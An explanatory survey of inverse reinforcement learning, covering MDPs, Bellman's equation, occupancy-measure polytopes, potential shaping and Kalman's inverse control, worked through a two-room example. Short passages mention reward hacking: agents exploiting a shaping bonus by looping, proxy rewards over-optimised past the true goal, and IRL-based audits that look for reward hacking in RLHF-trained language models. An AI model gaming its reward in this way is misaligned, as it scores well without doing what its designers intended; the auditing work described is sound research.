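# From reward to behaviour and back: optimal policies, occupancy measures and inverse reinforcement learning

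## Rewards, policies and visiting frequencies: the basic ideas

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. The agent can be a driver, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its goals are represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to revealed preference in economics and psychology, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

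Inferring a reward from behaviour involves the same chain of relationships as deriving behaviour from a reward. In a given environment, a reward function makes some ways of acting better than others and so leads to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The policy determines how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. These frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure. An observer sees only a finite sample of this behaviour, as trajectories, which are records of situations and actions in order.

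IRL infers a reward function from recorded trajectories. A typical method starts with a guess at the reward function, solves the forward problem of computing the visiting frequencies that the guess would produce, compares them with the frequencies in the trajectories, and revises the guess where they differ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, notes that inference requires solving the forward problem repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation when there are many situations to consider.

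### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made one after another. A state describes the present situation. In an example from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. An action is a choice open to the agent in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge.

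The transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. If the robot searches on a low battery, the charge may stay low, or the battery may run flat, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The reward function r(s,a) gives the expected reward for action a in state s. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. Finally, a start distribution gives the probability that the agent begins in each state. The robot might, for instance, start the morning with a full battery.

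"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the textbook treats it as a requirement on how the state is described. For example, if the robot's motor overheats after three searches in a row, the state has to include the number of recent searches as well as the battery charge.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. If each step is a day, someone who values a good meal tomorrow half as much as a good meal today has γ = 1/2. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted.

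The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory. If a commuter loses ten minutes to delays on three consecutive days, and each lost minute is a reward of −1, the return at γ = 1/2 is −10 − 5 − 2.5 = −17.5. A reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 2 at γ = 1/2. Multiplying the return by (1−γ) makes this 1, so the scaled return is a weighted average of the reward per step.

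A policy π is the agent's decision rule, which gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. "Cycle if it is dry, take the bus if it rains" is a deterministic policy. A commuter who, when it rains, takes the bus with probability 2/3 and cycles with probability 1/3 has a stochastic policy.

In the textbook, the reward comes from outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. In IRL, the reward function represents the preferences of whoever is acting. An engineer who built the can-collecting robot can look up its reward, but nobody can look up a commuter's, so a reward function for the commuter is a model that may fit well or badly. The textbook's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is a substantial assumption, and Skalse and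 Abate cite their own earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

### Values and visiting frequencies

To compare policies one needs to know how good it is to be in a state. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* also uses golf as a simple example. The state is the position of the ball. Each stroke gives a reward of −1 with no discounting, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes remaining. A player who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee on the textbook's course, so the value of the tee under that policy is −6.

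The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

V∗ and Q∗ are the largest values any policy can achieve. On the same golf course, Q∗ for using the driver at the tee is −3, since the best continuation is a second drive and then a putt. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q∗, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy and may have many.

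Skalse and Abate note that a policy can achieve the highest possible return from the start and still choose badly in states it never reaches. The textbook gives the example of TD-Gammon, a program that played backgammon with exceptional skill but may have made poor decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, because those positions never came up in games against experts. This matters for the inverse problem because recorded trajectories contain no direct evidence about choices in states the policy never reaches.

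How often a policy does reach each place is what the occupancy measure records. For a policy π it is

d(s,a) = (1−γ) [ Pr(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ Pr(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² Pr(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ].

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) gives the definition in this form and describes d(s,a) as the discounted frequency of visits to the pair, with earlier visits counting more than later ones. The factor (1−γ) makes the values sum to one. Skalse and Abate count triples of state, action and next state and leave the factor out, so their values sum to 1/(1−γ).

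The occupancy measure is useful because it makes the expected return linear in the reward. The sum of each entry of d times the reward for the same state-action pair is (1−γ) times the expected return. Computing d from the policy requires knowing the environment but not the rewards. The sum is like a shopping bill, with d as the quantities and r as the prices. In this analogy, IRL tries to recover the prices from the baskets a shopper brings home.

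### Reasons for running the chain backwards

One reason is to predict what an agent will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car merging into a congested motorway. The car needs to predict whether a driver already in the lane will brake, hold speed or accelerate, which depends on how that driver weighs speed against safety. Recordings of past merges contain evidence about those preferences.

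A copy of the driver's policy would also give predictions, at least on the same stretch of road. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a copied policy is tied to the transition function under which the expert acted, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to new ones. If the road turns icy, braking has different consequences and the old rule for when to brake may be dangerous, but the driver still wants to avoid a collision. An inferred reward may still fail to transfer, because behaviour in a single environment generally leaves part of the reward undetermined, and the best behaviour in a new environment may depend on that part.

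Economists also infer preferences from behaviour, in their case to predict the effects of new policies. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past data show little about how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the car market under alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax improved the welfare of most citizens, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The model's predictions are reliable only if the estimated preferences are accurate.

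IRL also helps when a designer knows what a machine should do but cannot write it down. Rawat and Rust quote the example of training a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg". Merging onto a motorway is similarly hard to specify. Arora and Doshi sketch a reward of +1 whenever the merging car brings its speed closer to that of the traffic near the junction, and −1 whenever it does the opposite. This reward captures the need to match speeds but not the need to keep a safe gap in front and behind. Each added term needs its own weight, and tuning these weights can become laborious.

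A mistake in a handwritten reward can lead to the wrong behaviour. The textbook warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them but lose the game. Learning the reward from demonstrations is one way to avoid this problem. Arora and Doshi report that researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application so far, which fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

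The remaining motive is to find out what a system is pursuing. It goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced IRL and proposed it both for acquiring skilled behaviour and for identifying the reward that a natural system optimises. More recent work applies it to artificial systems. Training shapes a large language model's goals, but they aren't written down anywhere, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats the model's outputs as demonstrations from which to infer and verify an objective. *IR$^3$* (2026) takes a similar approach to models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. It searches the recovered reward for features associated with reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended.

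These purposes set different standards of success. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's when measured by the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. That is enough for someone who wants a competent helicopter, but not for someone checking a system's motives, who would be misled by a wrong reward that reproduces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate draw the same distinction and focus mainly on the second kind of user.

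### A two-state example

One small MDP, with the same numbers throughout, illustrates most of what follows. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "switch". "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "switch" moves it to the other state. The agent starts in state 1, and the discount factor is γ = 1/2.

| State and action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 1 | 0 |
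| (1, switch) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, stay) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, switch) | 1 | 0 |

One can think of a person in a cold room with a warm room next door. Comfort comes from each period spent sitting in the warm room, not from walking through the door. A discount factor of 1/2 makes this person much more impatient than the agents in most applications, but it keeps the fractions simple.

Vector entries follow the order of the four pairs in the table, so r = (0,0,1,0). An occupancy measure is a vector of four nonnegative numbers that sum to one. With this reward, a policy's scaled return is the third entry of its occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the agent spends staying in state 2.

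In the inverse problem, an observer knows the states, the actions, the moves and γ, and has some trajectories, but does not know r. A policy here consists of two numbers, the probabilities of switching in states 1 and 2, while the reward consists of four. Even an observer who knew the policy exactly could not determine a single reward vector from it without further information. Rawat and Rust compare the number of policy and reward parameters in the same way for MDPs in general.

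### What the observer has to assume about behaviour

Suppose the agent stays in state 1 for three steps, then switches to state 2 and stays there. An observer who believes that the agent never makes mistakes must reject r = (0,0,1,0), because under that reward waiting in state 1 only delays the benefit. A faultless agent following a fixed policy would both stay and switch in state 1 only if the two actions were equally good there. An observer who allows for occasional mistakes can keep r = (0,0,1,0) and explain the delay as a mistake. An observer who thought that the agent was trying to avoid reward would reach nearly the opposite conclusion about state 2.

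The trajectory is the same in each case, but the assumption about how reward leads to behaviour differs. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and it maps a reward function, in a given environment, to a policy. IRL has to invert that map, so every IRL method contains a behavioural model, whether or not its designers state it. According to Skalse and Abate, most current methods use one of three behavioural models.

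- An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest Q∗ in each state.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with some probability, in proportion to the exponential of its Q∗ divided by a temperature, so that better actions are more likely.
- A soft-optimal agent maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions.

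The optimal model has difficulty explaining real data. Rawat and Rust point out that an MDP normally has a single best action in each state, while people often choose differently in what looks to an observer like the same state. The other two models both allow for this but are easy to confuse. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses its current action with some randomness but rates each action as if all its later choices would be optimal. A soft-optimal agent accounts for the randomness in its later choices when it rates actions.

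Skalse and Abate illustrate the idea with a choice between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection but slower if the traveller misses one. An optimal traveller takes the route with connections. Someone who expects to make mistakes may well prefer the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that caution. None of the three models accurately describes human decision-making. Skalse and Abate remark that doing so would amount to answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

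## From reward to optimal policy to occupancy measure, 1957 to 1999

The methods for computing what an optimal agent does are about four decades older than IRL. Richard Bellman presented the central idea in his book *Dynamic Programming* (1957). If an agent knows how much each state is worth, assuming it chooses optimally from there on, it only has to compare the actions available now, rather than whole series of future choices.

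### Bellman's equation and Howard's algorithm

For a discounted MDP, Bellman's idea gives one equation for each state:

V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) ].

The expression in brackets is Q∗(s,a), so the value of a state is the value of its best action. V∗ appears on both sides, but the equations have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. If two guesses at V∗ differ by at most 1 in every state, they differ by at most γ after one pass through the right-hand side, because the pass multiplies the guess by γ. A solution is unchanged by the pass, so two different solutions would have to stay equally far apart, which this shrinkage makes impossible. The shrinkage also means that value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, converges to V∗.

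In the two-room example, the equations are V∗(1) = max(½V∗(1), ½V∗(2)) and V∗(2) = max(1 + ½V∗(2), ½V∗(1)). The solution is V∗(1) = 1 and V∗(2) = 2. The warm room has value 2 because staying there gives a reward of 1 in every period, and the cold room has half that value because the warm room is one period away. Starting from (0,0), value iteration produces (0,1), then (1/2,3/2), then (3/4,7/4), and the error halves with each round after that. Q∗, in the order of the reward table, is (1/2, 1, 2, 1/2), so the optimal policy switches in state 1 and stays in state 2.

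Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) introduced a second algorithm, policy iteration, which works on policies directly. It alternates between an evaluation step and an improvement step. The evaluation step computes V^π for the current policy, which only requires solving linear equations. The improvement step changes the policy in states where some action has a higher Q^π than the policy's own choice. If taking a different action once and then resuming the old policy is better, taking that action on every visit is at least as good, so no state loses value. Because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the process must stop, and it can only stop at a policy whose values satisfy Bellman's equation.

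Suppose a person's initial policy is to stay in the cold room (state 1) and leave the warm one (state 2). Both states have value 0 under this policy. Staying in state 2 for one period would give 1, so the algorithm changes the choice there. The values are now 0 and 2. Switching in state 1 is therefore worth 1, while staying is worth 0, so the algorithm changes that choice too. The values become 1 and 2, and no other action would improve them.

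Bellman's equation determines V∗ uniquely, but more than one policy may be optimal. Suppose a small heater makes each period spent in the cold room worth 1/2, so that r = (1/2, 0, 1, 0). Staying there forever is now worth 1, the same as moving to the warm room. Every policy that stays in state 2 is therefore optimal, whatever it does in state 1. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal. An observer who sees an agent follow one optimal policy therefore cannot assume that the agent rejected the others.

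### Frequencies as the unknowns

The economist Alan Manne approached the same problem through linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959), he proposed this method as an alternative to Bellman's equations. The unknowns are the joint probabilities x_ij that the system is in state i and the decision is j. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrates the method with inventory control and adds that the close relationship between dynamic and linear programming is interesting regardless of its computational merits.

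Manne's probabilities were long-run frequencies without discounting. In *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, d'Epenoux (1963) combined Howard's and Manne's approaches for the discounted case, which he had first treated in a 1960 French article. With discounting, the unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure d.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers that sum to one is an occupancy measure. The agent can only leave the warm room as often as it has entered it. The flow constraints express this as one equation for each state s′, where μ is the start distribution:

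Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a).

The left side is the total frequency of visits to s′. The right side adds the visits that come from starting in s′ to those that come from arriving there from another or the same state. The arrivals are multiplied by γ because they occur one step after the visits they follow. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step. With probability 1−γ it ends, and a new run begins from the start distribution.

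For the two rooms, with d = (d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄), the constraints are

- d₁ + d₂ = ½ + ½(d₁ + d₄) for state 1,
- d₃ + d₄ = ½(d₂ + d₃) for state 2.

Adding the flow constraints shows that the four entries of d sum to one. The linear programme is to maximise the scaled return, r·d, subject to these constraints and d ≥ 0. Comparing the returns of the four deterministic policies is enough to solve it here.

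| Choice in state 1 | Choice in state 2 | Occupancy measure | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | A = (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| stay | switch | A = (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| switch | stay | B = (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| switch | switch | C = (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | 0 |

Under B, the agent switches at the first step, which has weight 1/2, and stays in state 2 at all later steps, which have a total weight of 1/2. Under C, it leaves state 1 at steps 0, 2, 4, …, whose weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/32, … sum to 2/3. B is optimal, with a scaled return of 1/2. This agrees with V∗(1) = 1, because scaling multiplies the return by 1−γ.

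### Values as the dual of frequencies

Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. When both have solutions, their optimal values are equal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the pair for discounted MDPs with the values as the primal and the occupancies as the dual. The primal programme is to minimise (1−γ) Σ μ(s) v(s), subject to

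v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state and action.

This programme replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a separate inequality for each action. The smallest number that is at least as large as every item on a list equals the largest item, so V∗ solves the programme. In the example, the constraint for staying in state 2 requires v(2) ≥ 2, and the one for switching in state 1 then requires v(1) ≥ 1. The smallest possible objective is ½ × 1 = 1/2, which equals the return of B.

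The two programmes also show where a poor policy loses its return. At V∗, the slack in each constraint is the amount by which its left side exceeds its right. For a pair (s,a), this is V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a), the return lost by taking that action once instead of the best one. In the example the slacks are (1/2, 0, 0, 3/2). Multiplying each slack by the frequency of its pair and summing gives the gap between a policy's scaled return and the optimum, because the flow constraints cancel the other terms. Policy A always makes a mistake that loses 1/2, and policy C makes one that loses 3/2 a third of the time, so both fall short of the optimum by 1/2. An occupancy measure is optimal when it puts no weight on any pair with positive slack, and only policy B's meets that condition here.

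The linear programme is also useful for computation, because it can be solved with the simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from one corner of the set of permitted solutions to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. For MDPs with deterministic moves, such as the two rooms, *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) proves that the method takes at most on the order of n³m² log² n iterations for n states and m actions, however close γ is to 1. Earlier polynomial bounds for the method held only if γ stayed below some fixed value less than 1.

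### The shape of the possible

The flow constraints are linear equations, so the occupancy measures that satisfy them form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube, possibly in many dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the set of all weighted averages of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. It has |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Two states and two actions give a two-dimensional shape inside a four-dimensional space. In the two-room example, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C.

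The corners come from deterministic policies. If a policy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in a state it visits, its occupancy measure lies strictly between those of two policies that each always take one of the actions there and match the original policy everywhere else. A point strictly between two others cannot be a corner. For example, a person who flips a coin each period in the cold room to decide whether to stay or move, and stays in the warm room once there, has d = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). This point is on the edge from A to B, two thirds of the way to B rather than halfway, because someone who stays after the first flip gets another chance to move.

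A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so every reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note printed directly after Manne's 1960 article, proves this from the properties of linear programmes.

The policy can be recovered from d by dividing each frequency by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_b d(s,b).

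For the coin-flipper, this gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 for switching in state 1. For A, it gives 0/0 in state 2 because the agent never goes there. This is why all policies that stay in state 1, including two deterministic ones, share A whatever they do in state 2.

The occupancy measure also discards the order and timing of events. The earlier agent that stays in state 1 for three steps, then switches and stays in state 2, has d = (7/8, 1/16, 1/16, 0). The formula turns this into a policy that switches out of state 1 with probability 1/15 at every step. An agent following this policy leaves at random rather than after exactly three steps, but it has the same d and so the same expected return under every reward function. The flow constraints also hold for agents with memory, so memory never allows an occupancy measure outside the polytope. Derman (1962) proved a related result in *On Sequential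 Decisions and Markov Chains*. For several control problems, the optimal rules belong to a subclass of all possible rules, and linear programming finds them.

As the reward changes gradually, the optimal corner stays the same until the reward crosses a threshold, then switches. Suppose the reward for staying in the cold room is x instead of 0. The return of A is then x, while the return of B is still 1/2. B is the only optimum while x is below 1/2, and A replaces it once x exceeds 1/2. We can therefore infer little about the exact value of x from the optimal policy. Kim and colleagues describe the set of rewards that make a given point such as B optimal as a cone, and IRL began in 2000 with the task of finding that set.

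A large change in behaviour can cause only a small loss in return. If an estimated reward is wrong by at most ε in every entry, then r·d is wrong by at most ε for every policy, because the entries of d sum to one. Optimising the estimate therefore loses at most 2ε in scaled return. For example, if the true value of x is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, the chosen policy is completely different but its true return is 0.01 lower.

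Larger errors in the reward are more dangerous, and optimising harder can make the result worse. Karwowski and colleagues sampled many small environments, each with a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes, and optimised the substitutes with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. The geometry of the polytope can explain this. Weak optimisation moves the occupancy measure in a direction that increases the return under both rewards. When the occupancy measure reaches a boundary, it has to change direction, and may then move towards a corner that is good for the substitute but bad for the true reward.

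### Estimating frequencies from recorded trajectories

Since d is an expected value over trajectories, an observer can estimate it by averaging over the recorded ones. With N trajectories of T steps each,

d̂(s,a) = (1−γ)/N × Σ_i Σ_t γ^t × [1 if trajectory i has (s,a) at step t, otherwise 0],

where t runs from 0 to T−1. No knowledge of the transition function is necessary.

Suppose an observer records the coin-flipper four times, for five steps each. It switches to the warm room at once in two runs, after one period in another, and after two periods in the last. The estimate is (10/32, 11/32, 10/32, 0), against true values of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Its entries sum to 31/32 because the steps after T have total weight γ^T, which is 1/32 here. All of the missing weight belongs to staying in state 2, where all four runs ended.

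This truncation matters more for patient agents. The missing weight falls below 1 percent after 7 steps at γ = 1/2, but only after 459 steps at γ = 0.99. Dividing the estimate by 1−γ^T makes it sum to one again, but this spreads the missing weight over the recorded pairs in proportion to their estimated weights, which is a guess about what the agent did next.

The estimate also has sampling error. Each trajectory contributes a number between 0 and 1 to each entry, so with N independent trajectories the standard error of an entry is at most 1/(2√N). With 100 trajectories, it is at most 0.05. That is precise enough for common actions but not for rare ones, and the agent may still visit a pair whose estimate is 0. When transitions are random, the estimate may also violate the flow constraints slightly, because the recorded transition frequencies will not exactly match the probabilities in P.

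*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives an interpretation of d that suggests another way to sample it. If we draw a step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t and record the state and action at that step, the probability distribution of the recorded pair is the occupancy measure d. At γ = 1/2, this amounts to tossing a coin after each step and recording the current pair the first time it lands heads. More than 99.9 percent of these draws fall within the first ten steps, so a change in behaviour after that has almost no effect on d.

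### Behaviour that no reward singles out

No reward makes a point inside the triangle the only optimum. For example, a person who flips a coin in both rooms has d = (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8), which lies inside the triangle. This point is a weighted average of the corners, with weights 3/8 on A, 1/4 on B and 3/8 on C, so its return under any reward is the same weighted average of the corners' returns. Since all three weights are positive, this average can equal the largest of the three returns only if all three are equal. Any reward that makes this person optimal therefore makes every policy optimal from the start state.

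The optimal model handles mixed actions poorly because r·d is linear in d. Milosevic and Scherf study objectives that are nonlinear in d, such as those that encourage exploration or diverse behaviour. Such an objective can have a single optimum in the interior. The entropy bonus of a soft-optimal agent has this effect.

Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, action and next state, also cannot express some deterministic behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They considered only deterministic policies and judged them by their value from the start state.

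Some of their counterexamples involve policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. In the two-room example, no reward function can rank staying in 1 and staying in 2 if you get there above staying in 1 and leaving 2 if you get there, since both policies have occupancy A. This is arguably a defect of the task, because the two policies produce the same behaviour.

Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. The task is to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states, as when someone wants to work on exactly one day of each weekend. The states are Saturday and Sunday, and the actions are work and rest. Two policies are acceptable, and a reward that makes both optimal must make working and resting equally good on each day. Working on both days or on neither is then also optimal. The reward for Sunday cannot depend on what happened on Saturday unless the state includes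 it. With "worked yesterday" added to the state, a suitable reward is easy to write. An observer who leaves that fact out of the state can fit a reward to this person only by also counting weekends the person would reject as optimal.

Abel and colleagues also examined a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Some tasks that no reward can express when acceptable policies must be equal can be expressed under this standard. One is "Do not work on both days", which has three acceptable policies. Any reward that gives those three the same value also gives it to the fourth, working on both days. A small penalty for each day worked puts the fourth policy last, although the other three are not all equal.

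They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists, using the fact that return is linear in d. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes the visiting frequencies of those policies and of all policies that differ from one of them in a single action. It then solves a linear programme for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal returns and separates them from the rest by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

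To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the result does not show how often tasks that people care about are inexpressible. They also proved that some tasks remain inexpressible even when the designer can choose the discount factor or the transition function as well as the reward. Other tasks they found have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible in several classes, including multi-objective and risk-averse tasks.

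### Changes of reward that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant k to every reward adds k to every scaled return, which also leaves the ranking unchanged. Both results are familiar from utility theory. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that a much larger family of changes also preserves the ranking.

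They were interested in reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on training animals through simple steps. Careless shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer gives the agent a bonus b each time it walks from the cold room into the warm one. The return of B becomes 1/2 + b/2 and that of C becomes 2b/3. Once b exceeds 3, the best policy is C, which walks back and forth for ever, collecting the bonus.

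Potential shaping avoids this by charging for the way back. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Written as a function of state and action, the new reward is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof follows the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, they add up to

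[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) + γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, and the second term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

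The argument holds for any starting state, so V^π(s) and Q^π(s,a) both fall by Φ(s) for every policy. The difference between them stays the same, so each mistake loses as much value as before. The course notes point out that nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal, and they credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

With Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1, the reward of the two-room example changes as follows.

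| State and action | Old reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 0 | ½·0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| (1, switch) | 0 | ½·1 − 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2, stay) | 1 | ½·1 − 1 = −1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2, switch) | 0 | ½·0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

The return of A is still 0, that of B is ½·½ + ½·½ = 1/2, and that of C is ⅔·½ − ⅓·1 = 0. All three are unchanged because the potential of the start state is 0. If Φ(1) were 1 and Φ(2) were 0, all three would fall by 1/2.

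The shaping terms are the changes to the reward that preserve the difference in return between any two points of the triangle. The reward r has four entries and the potential has two, so these differences depend on only two independent combinations of the entries of r.

Choosing V∗ as the potential turns the reward into (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2), the slacks of the linear programme with their signs reversed. The best action in each state has reward 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so an agent with no foresight would behave optimally. The environment and the optimal policy have not changed, so an observer cannot tell from optimal behaviour in one environment whether the agent looks ahead to distant rewards or responds to immediate ones.

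Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Unless one assumes more about the MDP, any added reward that does not come from a potential may lead to suboptimal policies. This qualification matters for IRL because the observer usually knows the environment, and many other reward changes can then be harmless too, as the jump from B to A at x = 1/2 illustrates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

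The observer of the two rooms could explain B equally well with r = (0, 0, 1, 0) or r′ = (0, 1/2, 1/2, −1). Under r, the person enjoys sitting in the warm room and is indifferent to walking through the door. Under r′, the person enjoys walking in as much as sitting there and strongly dislikes walking out. The observer could not tell the two apart with any amount of data from this environment, even after seeing how the person ranks every other policy.

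## The inverse question in control theory and economics, 1964 to 2002

Engineers were working on the inverse problem more than thirty years before it was called IRL. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy, looked for the criteria that lead to it, and found ways to solve some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman gave a full answer for one important class of controllers in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964).

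### Kalman's linear controllers

Kalman's state x is a list of continuous quantities, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, measured from a target at zero. It changes at the rate ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u is the control and A and B are fixed matrices. A linear control law u = −Kx makes the correction proportional to the deviation. Normally the designer picks a quadratic cost,

∫ (xᵀWx + uᵀRu) dt,

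in which W penalises deviations and R penalises effort, and then computes the best K. Kalman took K as given and asked for which W and R, if any, it is optimal.

A one-dimensional case illustrates the answer. Suppose ẋ = x + u, so that a deviation grows if uncorrected, and the cost is ∫ (wx² + u²) dt. If the lowest achievable cost from x is px², the best control minimises u² + 2pxu. This gives u = −px, so an optimal controller u = −kx has k = p. Along the optimal path, the cost incurred must equal the fall in px², which requires w = k² − 2k. A controller with k = 3 is therefore optimal for w = 3. Any k above 1 brings the deviation to zero, but k = 1.5 is optimal only if w = −0.75, which means that the cost function rewards deviations.

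Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, summarise the general result for a single control variable. If the control can steer every part of the state and the control law responds to every part of it, an optimal law is stable. A law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components. In the example, feedback multiplies the effect of such a variation at frequency ω by √((ω²+1)/(ω²+(k−1)²)), and for a stable controller this factor is below 1 only if k exceeds 2.

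Without Kalman's restrictions the question is trivial, because, as Obermayer and Muckler point out, one can always define a cost under which a given control system is optimal, even an unstable one. Even with the restrictions, the cost is often not unique. With two state variables and R fixed, the control law contains two numbers and the symmetric matrix W contains three, so different costs can lead to the same law. These costs differ by the continuous-time counterpart of potential shaping.

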